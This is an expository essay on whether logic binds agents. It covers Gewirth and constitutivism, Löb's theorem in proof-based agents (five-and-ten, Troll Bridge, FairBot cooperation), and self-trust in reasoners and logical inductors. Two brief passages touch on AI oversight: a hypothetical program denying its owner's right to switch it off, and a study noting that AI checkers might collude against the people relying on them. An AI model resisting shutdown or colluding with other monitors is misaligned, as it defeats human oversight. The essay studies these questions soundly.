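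This depends on whether shmagents are like rocks. Silverstein argues that a being without the defining feature of agency would not resemble an agent at all, just as a game without the board, the pieces or the rules would not resemble chess. That seems right if the feature is the ability to choose means to ends, but much less convincing if it is Korsgaard's self-constitution or Velleman's intelligibility. A system might predict what would happen if it went through each door, compare the results and choose the better one without caring whether this made sense to it. Even if this isn't acting, it is similar enough to acting for Enoch's argument.

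Ferrero would say that such a system casts doubt on Velleman's account of agency, not on constitutivism in general. But an undemanding definition of agency, which makes agency hard to avoid, may yield little beyond a requirement to take the means to one's ends. A richer definition might yield more, but an effective system could fail to satisfy it. Ferrero suspects that the general concept of agency is too thin to produce substantive norms, and he leaves open whether a richer account would succeed.

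Beyleveld chooses the undemanding definition of an agent, as anyone able and disposed to pursue purposes voluntarily. A shmagent who does this is an agent, whatever he calls himself, and he remains one even if he rejects the PGC. This is probably the best answer to Enoch. But because agents in this sense need not share any particular aim, Beyleveld has to derive all of morality from the bare pursuit of purposes. To do that, he needs the disputed step from "I must have these" to "I have a right to these".

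### What a refusal would amount to

Even if Gewirth's argument were sound, an agent could fail to believe the PGC. In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth describes every agent as making the judgements "implicitly". An agent can be committed to a claim in this way without having thought of it, just as someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems she has never heard of. Robert Nozick joked about arguments so powerful that anyone who refused the conclusion would die. Millard Shumaker complained that Agnes has no categorical reason to obey the PGC unless the "pain of contradiction" is bound to deter her from breaking it. Beyleveld rejects that requirement. He thinks it makes sense to say that Agnes ought to comply with the principle only if she could fail to care about it. On his account, the argument does not predict what any agent will do.

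If Gewirth's argument works, an agent who makes the judgements it starts from cannot consistently reject the PGC. *Safety without alignment* (2023) claims that, if Gewirth is right, the PGC binds any human or artificial general intelligence that acts with purpose and reasons rationally. Much depends on what that reasoning includes. We could say that a program that chooses its actions by a utility function regards outcomes with high utility as good, and it may well protect whatever it needs to bring them about. It can also prefer that nobody interferes and predict that somebody will. It can do all this without being inconsistent or judging what anyone ought to do. (Whether its preferences must be consistent with one another is a separate matter, which bears on what can fix an agent's wants.) If the program also claimed that its owner had no right to switch it off, it would be making the kind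 of judgement that Gewirth's argument needs.

A consistent system can still be open to criticism. If the argument works for people, each person must hold that every agent ought to respect the rights of others, and so is committed to condemning any agent that violates those rights, whether or not it has contradicted itself. This may be a more natural complaint than inconsistency, since burglary victims, for example, usually object to the theft rather than to the burglar's reasoning. The second Pomona page also expresses doubt that proving a wrongdoer inconsistent would capture what is morally wrong with what he did.

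Constitutivists hold that an agent that has the aim of action but pursues it badly fails by its own standard. They don't count a system without that aim as an agent, so the standard doesn't apply to it. Korsgaard or Velleman could deny that such a system was acting when it went through the left door, but that wouldn't change which door it went through.

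## The view that a proof binds an agent built to follow proofs

A programmer can make a program search for proofs about its own behaviour and act on what it finds. There is then no need to argue that every thinker or agent must follow proofs, because this program does so by construction. Suppose a program faces the two doors from earlier and examines every possible proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of up to k symbols. Let L be the sentence "this program goes left". We could write the program in either of these ways:

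- **Obliging:** if the search finds a proof of L, go left. Otherwise, go right.
- **Contrary:** if the search finds a proof of L, go right. Otherwise, go left.

For the obliging program, L is true if and only if L has a proof of up to k symbols. Apart from the limit on length, this makes L a Henkin sentence, equivalent to its own provability. PA proves "if L is provable, then L" from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves L. If k is large enough, the program finds a proof of L and goes left. By the same reasoning, swapping "left" and "right" throughout the code would send the program through the right door.

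For the contrary program, L is true if and only if it has no proof of up to k symbols, so L resembles Gödel's sentence. If the search found a proof, the program would go right and PA would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that PA proves only truths, the search fails and the program goes left. PA can prove L here too, with a proof that checks every candidate in turn, but that proof is longer than k symbols. The program that follows proofs also goes left, but it does so because it finds a proof that it will.

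### The five-and-ten problem

A proof-based agent usually searches for proofs about what follows from each of its actions, and then picks the action with the better result. Demski and Garrabrant offer such an agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, when all it cares about is how much money it gets. Slightly reworded, the agent and its world are these two programs:

```
AGENT
  search all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof of
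    "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y"
    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds one with x greater than y: take 5
  otherwise: take 10

WORLD
  if the agent takes 5: pay 5
  if the agent takes 10: pay 10
```

Each program can refer to the other by the same trick that lets a sentence describe itself. If k is large enough, the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten, which pays more. To see why, let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

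1. Suppose that S has a proof the agent can find.
2. The agent then has a proof with x greater than y, so it takes 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of S has a false "if" part. In arithmetic, that makes it true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 only trace what two short programs do.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
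7. The agent finds a proof of S and takes 5.

The agent responds only to proofs of limited length, so steps 5 and 6 strictly need a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs, which Andrew Critch later proved.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical error and S is true. PA also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10, which follows directly from the world's program. The two results would contradict each other only if the agent took the ten, and it never does. The agent goes wrong by treating S as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten, when the second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking doesn't help, because an agent with a very small k finds no proof and takes the ten by default, while one with a larger k finds the proof and gets five dollars less.

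People seem to avoid this mistake. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the ten and wonders what would happen if she took the five. She may come up with an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because it only counts against the bill she was going to leave anyway. The agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better bill, so it never takes that bill and never tests the prediction.

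### Proof order and uncertainty

The agent above treats the two bills unequally, taking the five when it finds a suitable proof and the ten when it doesn't. We could instead have it accept the first proof it finds about the two payoffs and take whichever bill that proof favours. Its choice then depends on the order of the search. If the agent looks at short proofs first, it takes the ten, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value.

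Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on the world being simple. Suppose we replace the world with a program that provably pays the same amounts but computes them through a long, complicated calculation. A straightforward proof must then include that calculation to establish what the ten pays. A spurious proof can omit it because it relies on the agent not taking the ten. The spurious proof may therefore be shorter, in which case the agent will find it first.

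Making the agent slightly unsure of itself doesn't help much either. If it is 95 per cent certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the usual argument can still work within that 95 per cent. Even when uncertainty lets the agent rate every action, the ratings can be silly. In another of their examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do all sorts of harmful things. If this is its only reason for going left, it hasn't learned whether the right path itself is bad.

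A more promising idea is to make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn that taking the ten gets it ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an action taken rarely and at random can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of random theft but would not hire a guard whose policy was to steal. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that stealing is profitable.

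### Doing whatever one can prove one will not do

A different repair adds a rule that the agent applies before anything else: if it can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". An agent with a consistent logic never has to act on the rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would find the proof and take the ten. PA could then also prove, by tracing the program's steps, that the agent takes the ten, so PA would be inconsistent.

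The rule solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that S were provable. From S, if the agent takes 10, it gets 0, and from the world's program, if it takes 10, it gets 10. Together these imply that the agent does not take 10. As soon as the agent proved that, the new rule would make it take the ten, and S would be false. So the provability of S no longer leads to the truth of S, and Löb's theorem has nothing to work on. The agent finds no spurious proof and takes the ten. (With limited searches, the new rule has to cover slightly longer proofs than the main search does, because getting from S to "the agent does not take 10" takes a few extra lines.)

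In effect, the agent can't learn its own choice by proof before making it. An outside observer can still prove what the agent will do by tracing its program, but that proof must be longer than any the agent examines. In problems as simple as this one, the agent also can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, because together they would imply that it won't take that action.

### Troll Bridge

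The repair does not deal with every self-defeating proof. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* problem, an agent can cross a bridge or stay. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and PA, the agent's logic, is inconsistent. Hardly anybody doubts that PA is consistent, so the bridge looks safe.

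Suppose the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields either 10 or 0, and so is at least as good as staying. Let E be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following reasoning can be formalized in PA.

1. Suppose that E is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Since it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so it proves that the agent gets −10 and also that it gets 10 or 0. PA is therefore inconsistent.
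4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if E is provable, then if the agent crosses, it gets −10. In other words, if E is provable, E is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

The agent finds this proof and stays where it is. The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Even if the explosion cost a penny and reaching the far bank earned a fortune, the agent would stay, because it would have proved that crossing loses a penny.

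Adding the rule about defying proofs does not make the agent cross. It only adds another way to cross, which is for the agent to prove that it will not cross and then cross anyway. That would also mean PA is inconsistent, so it would set off the explosion. In the five-and-ten problem, S implied that the agent would not take the ten, which triggered the rule. E implies only that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. To get from this to a proof that it will not cross, the agent would need to prove that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA can't do. The rule is therefore never triggered.

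The agent's caution has some merit. If it found itself doing what it had proved to be disastrous, it would have good reason to distrust its logic. But crossing can't make PA inconsistent, any more than stepping on the scales can make a person overweight. If PA is consistent, the troll will do nothing, and the agent gives up 10 to avoid evidence of an inconsistency that doesn't exist.

An agent that obeys proofs about its own actions thus risks the five-and-ten mistake, in which its obedience makes a spurious proof valid and leaves it worse off. An agent that defies such proofs would take at least one course of action only if its logic had failed, and the troll penalizes it for doing so. Returning to obedience would not solve Troll Bridge, though, since the six steps above never use the rule about defiance.

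Both agents predict what an action would lead to by using statements of the form "if the agent does this, it gets that." An agent that made these predictions some other way could accept E and still expect to cross safely. Demski and Garrabrant think that human decision-makers must use some other way, but they don't claim to know what it is.

### Programs that cooperate

The same reasoning can help the agents that use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more point by defecting. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can base its choice on what it learns about the other.

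One solution is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. This works, but a single extra comment in one program's code is enough to stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Another solution is to run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that both try this will simulate each other simulating each other and never finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both to defect.

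In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both is easily turned into a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

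The proof doesn't assume that the two programs have the same code, so they can be in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms are strong enough. One FairBot could have the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and it would still cooperate with a FairBot whose extra axiom is that PA is consistent. But the false axiom would make the first FairBot easy to exploit. For example, a player that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects. The false axiom implies that this player cooperates, so the first FairBot would cooperate with it and get nothing.

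*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows in an appendix that neither player gains by switching from FairBot to another program. If one player switches to a program that defects, the remaining FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the player who switched gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. Before cooperating, their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, because FairBot does so only if PA fails to prove that the defector cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove even that. PrudentBot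 cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of a proof, so no computer could run their FairBot as they define it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved what happens when there is a limit. FairBot_k is a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k symbols. If k is tiny, it finds no proof and defects even against a copy of itself. Critch reports that he and dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists all guessed wrong at first about what happens when k is enormous.

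Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of up to n symbols". Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f that grows fast enough. Suppose that PA proves, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. To apply this to the FairBots, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) be k. The program cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k symbols that its copy cooperates, so the displayed condition holds. Two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

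The proof follows Löb's, with a running count of the symbols each step needs. A sentence about FairBot_k has to mention k, and writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. When k is 10¹⁰⁰, that is only 333 digits. The proof also has to establish that certain other proofs exist, but Critch expects this to multiply its length by no more than a constant in a well-designed system. The length of the proof that the two programs cooperate therefore grows roughly as log k, while the search can handle proofs of length k. Once k is large enough, each program can find the proof without an endless regress of reasoning about the other's reasoning.

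Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs that satisfy a condition he calls fairness. Roughly, a fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and the allowed proof length increases with the length of the opponent's program. All such programs cooperate with one another once their search limits are high enough.

### Payor's lemma

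Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, gives cooperation by a shorter argument. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. x, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 5.

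This proof needs only D1 and D2. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, it does not use the diagonal lemma or D3, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable.

The lemma applies to cooperation in a group of any size. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, the statement that the group cooperates if its cooperation is provable. Then a proof of □x → x makes every member cooperate. This is the assumption the lemma needs, so PA proves that everyone cooperates.

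Under this rule, a member cooperates only if everyone does, provided that PA proves only truths. Members do not need a proof that the others will cooperate, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it also proves x.

### What a machine-checked version found

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put the theory of these programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, cites this work as a machine-checked version of cooperation by Löb's theorem.

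One of their new results concerns CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two CupodBots with large enough search limits defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier than that of FairBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other cooperates. CupodBot's code is FairBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so Löb's theorem supplies a proof of defection instead of cooperation.

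The same swap shows that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates whenever they meet with the same search limit, which settles a problem that had been open. In the logic that Duclaux and colleagues use, the names of the two actions differ only in where they appear in a program. Swapping the names turns any proof into another proof of the same length and turns each of these two programs into the other, so the programs must do opposite things. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

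Other pairings remain unsettled because it can be hard to prove that a search has failed. The contrary program at the two doors, for example, goes left because its search for proofs of up to k symbols fails. If a proof of up to k symbols showed that this search fails, it would also show that the program goes left. The search would then have found that proof and would not have failed. A proof that a search fails can therefore take more symbols than the search covers.

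This affects FairBot_k when it meets a program that cooperates only because its own search found no proof. FairBot_k has to prove, within its limit, that a search of the same size fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k can prove this, their system has a proof of about n symbols that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it doesn't, FairBot_k may defect against a program that is cooperating. FairBot's cooperation with itself doesn't need such a proof because it depends on searches that succeed.

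Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much the programs know about each other. A proof about the other player's code is useful only if it is about the right code. If a program has only a rough idea of which opponent it faces, it may prove that several likely opponents would cooperate and then lose to a different one that defects. In their simulations with eight programs, cooperation depended sharply on this knowledge. At one level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs had 47 per cent of the information needed to identify an opponent, but full cooperation appeared at 48 per cent. This interests the researchers partly because AI systems meant to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them.

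### Whether the sentence or the code does the forcing

The swapped programs count against the view that a theorem forces an agent to act, even though a theorem settles what the agent does in every one of these cases. Löb's theorem is the same for two FairBots as for two CupodBots, yet the FairBots cooperate and the CupodBots defect. Barasz and colleagues remark that, on the face of it, either outcome seems consistent for two FairBots. In their view, two FairBots cooperate because each program acts when it finds a proof of cooperation, and that is a feature of the code.

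The five-and-ten problem supports the same conclusion. If we rewrite the agent so that it ignores proofs and always takes the ten, it gets 10 and S is false, so a sound system can't prove S. The truth of S therefore depends on the agent's code. S is true, and provable, only of an agent whose code would respond to a proof of S by taking the five.

Still, a programmer who has written FairBot_k and set k high enough cannot choose the result. Two copies will cooperate, even if the programmer expected them to defect, as Critch and his colleagues did. Similarly, a calculator's designer decides that it will do addition but not what 7 + 5 equals.

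Critch sees the case as a challenge to causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would cause. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer affects the other. Critch argues that a program cannot collect the 3 by printing "defect" against a FairBot. A FairBot cooperates only if it has proved, from the code it read, that the other program will cooperate. A program that printed "defect" would have different code, and no such proof would exist. The cooperation depends causally on each program having read the other's code, and that code already determined both answers.

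Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related kind of control. If an agent does whatever a reliable predictor says it will do, the predictor can steer it by choosing which prediction to announce. They say the predictor can select only among the possibilities that the agent's pattern of responses leaves open. For a proof-based agent, that pattern is in the code, so whoever writes the code decides which proofs can affect what the agent does.

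## What a consistent agent can believe about its own reasoning

The troll could deter the agent from crossing only because the agent could not prove that its own logic was consistent. No consistent agent of that kind can prove this. The logician Raymond Smullyan explained why in *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of puzzles that replaces formal systems with people and provability with belief.

### Smullyan's reasoners

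Let Bp mean that a reasoner believes p now or will believe it later. Smullyan grades reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs. A type 4 reasoner, the most self-aware, meets four conditions.

1. She believes every tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". If she believes p and "if p, then q", she believes q.
2. She believes that she draws conclusions in this way: (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq.
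3. Whenever she believes p, she believes that she believes it.
4. She believes that she has this awareness: Bp → BBp.

Conditions 2 to 4 are the derivability conditions from Löb's proof, with "believes" in place of "proves".

Smullyan sends this reasoner to an island where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and every native is one or the other. She has come to treat her rheumatism in the sulphur baths. Her doctor, whom she trusts, has told her that the cure is largely psychological: if she believes it will work, it will. This does not reassure her, because she has no reason to think she will ever believe it. Then a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." She reasons as follows.

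1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. I will then believe what he said, that if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
2. I will also be aware of believing that he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work.
3. According to my doctor, if I believe that, the cure will work.
4. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
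5. I now believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

She has learned nothing about sulphur. If her doctor was right, her new belief is true. If he was wrong, she believes it anyway.

The native is needed only to give the reasoner a sentence k for which she believes k ↔ (Bk → the cure will work). This k is the sentence L from Löb's proof, again with belief in place of provability. Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if for every q there is a sentence k for which she believes k ↔ (Bk → q). A reasoner who can use the diagonal lemma on her own beliefs can get these sentences without natives. In Smullyan's version of Löb's theorem, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who believes "if I ever believe q, then q is true" will believe q.

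So a reasoner who believes "if I ever believe that it is snowing in Lima, then it is" will come to believe that it is snowing in Lima. If she trusted herself fully, accepting such a conditional for every sentence, she would believe every sentence. She can safely accept the conditional only for sentences she already believes. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she keeps to this limit.

### From Löb's theorem to consistency

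A system such as Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Let ⊥ be a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

1. PA is consistent if and only if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency.
2. Because ⊥ is false, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥.
3. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥.
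4. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ⊥, which makes it inconsistent.

By the same argument, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who believes that she is consistent becomes inconsistent. Other people can believe that she is consistent without becoming inconsistent themselves, and they may be right.

We can prove that arithmetic is consistent, though not within arithmetic. Smullyan therefore thinks people can be misled by the mathematician André Weil's joke that God exists because arithmetic is consistent and the Devil exists because we can't prove it. A proof within arithmetic would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent arithmetic would prove its own consistency too. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he claims to be always truthful.

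The limit causes more trouble when an agent has to rely on conclusions it has not reached yet. If it wants to leave a calculation until tomorrow, or build a successor to carry it out, the agent needs some reason to expect the answer to be right.

A reasoner who can't believe that she is consistent does not have to believe that she is inconsistent. If she did believe it, she would have at least one false belief, either that one or, if she is right, ⊥. The weaker belief that at least one of her beliefs is false is always correct, because if it were false, all her beliefs would be true, including that one.

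### What the result assumes

The result requires a reasoner who believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs, is aware of those beliefs, and can form self-referential sentences about them.

People don't believe every tautology. There are infinitely many, and Smullyan concedes that believing them all would take something like immortality. Someone who believes in her own consistency may never take the steps that lead to a contradiction. If she did, she would probably give up a premise rather than go on to believe everything. People are also not always aware of what they believe. A man may sincerely deny thinking that his neighbour's dog is dangerous, but cross the road whenever he sees it.

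Self-referential sentences are easy to form in English, but a listener can reject the equivalence that causes the problem. Smullyan advises visitors to the island to doubt that every native is a knight or a knave. The equivalence can't be rejected in PA, because the diagonal lemma makes it a theorem. A program that lists the theorems of PA forever therefore meets all three assumptions. A program that stops after a fixed time is not closed under logic, but Critch's theorem about proofs of limited length shows that it may still have the same problem.

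Believing that she is never wrong can lead even a reasoner with less self-awareness to a false conclusion. Suppose she meets only the first of the four conditions, and a native tells her, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." She reasons that if he were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would believe that he was a knight. Since she is never wrong, he would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. She therefore concludes that he is a knight. But he said she would never believe this, so he is a knave and her conclusion is false. The belief that one is merely consistent is weaker, and the argument against it needs all four conditions. This suggests that an agent might keep its belief in its own consistency by giving up some self-awareness.

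### Two weaker logics

Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard logics of knowledge and belief cannot consistently include self-referential sentences. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction and is aware of what she does and doesn't believe. If we add self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for her beliefs, and the logic proves that she does believe a contradiction. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and she knows this about herself. If we again add self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that she knows every sentence, true or false.

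Ahrenbach's two logics drop the axiom that an agent who believes or knows something is aware of it. They keep closure under logic, the truth of whatever is known, and the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. They also keep the principle that knowing something implies believing it. With K for "knows", each logic then adds a weaker link between an agent's beliefs and her view of them:

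- **Reasonable belief:** Bp → ¬B¬Kp. If she believes p, she does not believe that she doesn't know p.
- **Supported belief:** Bp → ¬K¬Kp. If she believes p, she does not know that she doesn't know p.

Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at six. Under either logic, she may be unsure whether she knows this. Under the first, she can't believe that she doesn't know it. Under the second, she can believe that she doesn't know it, but she can't know that she doesn't. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that she believes she knows whatever she believes, because it would bring back full awareness of her beliefs, and Löb's theorem with it.

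In both logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, including that she never believes a contradiction. She therefore believes that she is consistent, and Löb's proof can't show that this belief makes her inconsistent, because it needs the dropped axiom.

Ahrenbach's remedy of dropping an axiom may work for belief, which his logics do not assume to be true, but knowledge needs a further restriction. Let S be the sentence "I do not know this sentence", and suppose that the logic proves S ↔ ¬KS. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow such sentences. If the agent knew S, it would be true, so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know S. By the equivalence, this proves S. Since she knows whatever the logic proves, she also knows S, which is a contradiction. This is a form of the Knower paradox, and it does not use the axiom that Ahrenbach drops. He tests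 his logics with models that cannot include such a sentence, so the tests do not reveal the problem.

### Credences about credences

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace belief with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. The institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

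Let P(φ) be an agent's credence in φ, where φ may itself be about the agent's credences. The principle is that for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If the agent's credence in rain is 0.7, the agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71. It is just as certain about any narrower interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

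That small allowance is enough to deal with sentences like the Liar. Let G be the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5".

- Suppose P(G) is below 0.5. By the principle, the agent is certain that it is below 0.5. It is then certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is above 0.5. The agent is certain of that, and so certain that G is false. P(G) is then 0, which is also a contradiction.
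- So P(G) must be 0.5. The agent is certain that its credence is within a millionth of 0.5, or any other margin we name. But it can remain undecided about whether the credence is slightly below 0.5, and give that a probability of 0.5.

If the agent were certain that its credence in G was exactly 0.5, it would be certain that G was false, and the contradiction would return. G is false, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. The agent therefore assigns a credence of 0.5 to a false sentence about itself, and it has no better option under the principle.

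Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* credits Christiano with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to show that such credences exist. The theorem does not provide a way to compute them. The principle covers only how well the agent knows its own credences, so an agent could satisfy it and still predict rain badly.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* builds on Kripke's theory of truth instead. It restates self-awareness using the word "true": if it is true that the agent's credence in φ has a certain value, the agent is certain that this is true. If a sentence like G never receives a truth value, as in Kripke's treatment of the Liar, the restated principle does not constrain the agent.

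### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives an algorithm that computes credences of this general kind, though far too slowly for practical use. The algorithm revises its credences in mathematical sentences each day. We can treat a credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

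Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the prices of tickets on the three outputs keep adding up to 90 cents. A trader could make 10 cents every time by buying one of each, since the winning ticket pays $1. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the total close to $1, even when it can't predict the output.

A logical inductor based on PA also learns to trust PA. For any computable function f, its credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. This holds even if f grows too fast for the inductor to check all those proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive by itself, because an algorithm could do the same by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But that algorithm would trust inconsistent theories for a long time, while a logical inductor learns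 to distrust them promptly.

If PA's axioms are true, PA can neither prove nor refute the sentence saying that it has no contradictions of any length. The inductor's credence in any such sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes completely sure that PA is consistent, even though it becomes almost sure that PA has no contradiction within any length we can compute.

A logical inductor also learns what its own credences are. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same theory, considers a sentence that is true if and only if the inductor's credence in it on day n is below 0.5. Traders would profit by buying tickets if the price stayed noticeably below 50 cents, because the tickets would pay out, and by selling them if it stayed noticeably above. The credences therefore converge on 0.5, as with G.

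The property closest to self-trust is that the inductor's credence in a sentence today, conditional on its credence being above p on some later day, is roughly p or higher. For example, its credence in a conjecture, conditional on another month of computing bringing it to 90 per cent confidence, is already about 90 per cent or higher. An agent needs this kind of trust to leave a calculation until later.

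The exact theorem has to be loosened slightly because of sentences such as "My credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is above 0.5, this sentence is false, so on that supposition the inductor should not give it 50 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count a later credence that is only just above the threshold as only partly above it. In this example, tomorrow's credence will be so close to 0.5 that it hardly counts as above 0.5.

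These are all guarantees about the long run. If we set all the inductor's credences to 0 on day 23 and change nothing else, it is still a logical inductor, but the theorems would not help a user who consulted it that day.

### Machines that know their own program

An agent that is a program might also want to know which program it is. Logicians have studied this question for an idealized machine that knows arithmetic, draws every logical conclusion and is aware of what it knows. The machine is truthful, meaning that whatever it knows is true. As Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, sets out, the possibilities are these:

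| What the truthful machine knows about itself | Possible? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| That it is truthful, and that it is some machine | Yes | Carlson |
| That it is truthful, and which machine it is | No | Reinhardt |
| Which machine it is, but not that it is truthful | Yes | Alexander |

The difference between the first two rows is like the difference between knowing that somebody ate the cake and knowing who did. In the first row, the machine knows that some program e outputs exactly what the machine knows, while in the second row it knows this of a particular e.

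To see why the second row is impossible, suppose a machine knows that it is program e. By the diagonal lemma, there is an arithmetical sentence D equivalent to "program e never outputs D". Since the machine knows that e outputs exactly what it knows, it can work out that D is true if and only if it does not know D. It also knows that whatever it knows is true, so it reasons that if it knew D, then D would be true and it would not know D. It concludes that it does not know D, and therefore that D is true. But then it knows D, which contradicts its conclusion that it does not.

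A machine that doesn't know its own program can't carry out this argument. In these systems the diagonal lemma applies to arithmetical properties, such as being an output of program e, and knowledge is not defined as one of them. The machine can therefore get a sentence about its own knowledge from the lemma only through its code. Even if it has a complete listing of program e in memory, it can't carry out the argument unless it knows that the listing is its own.

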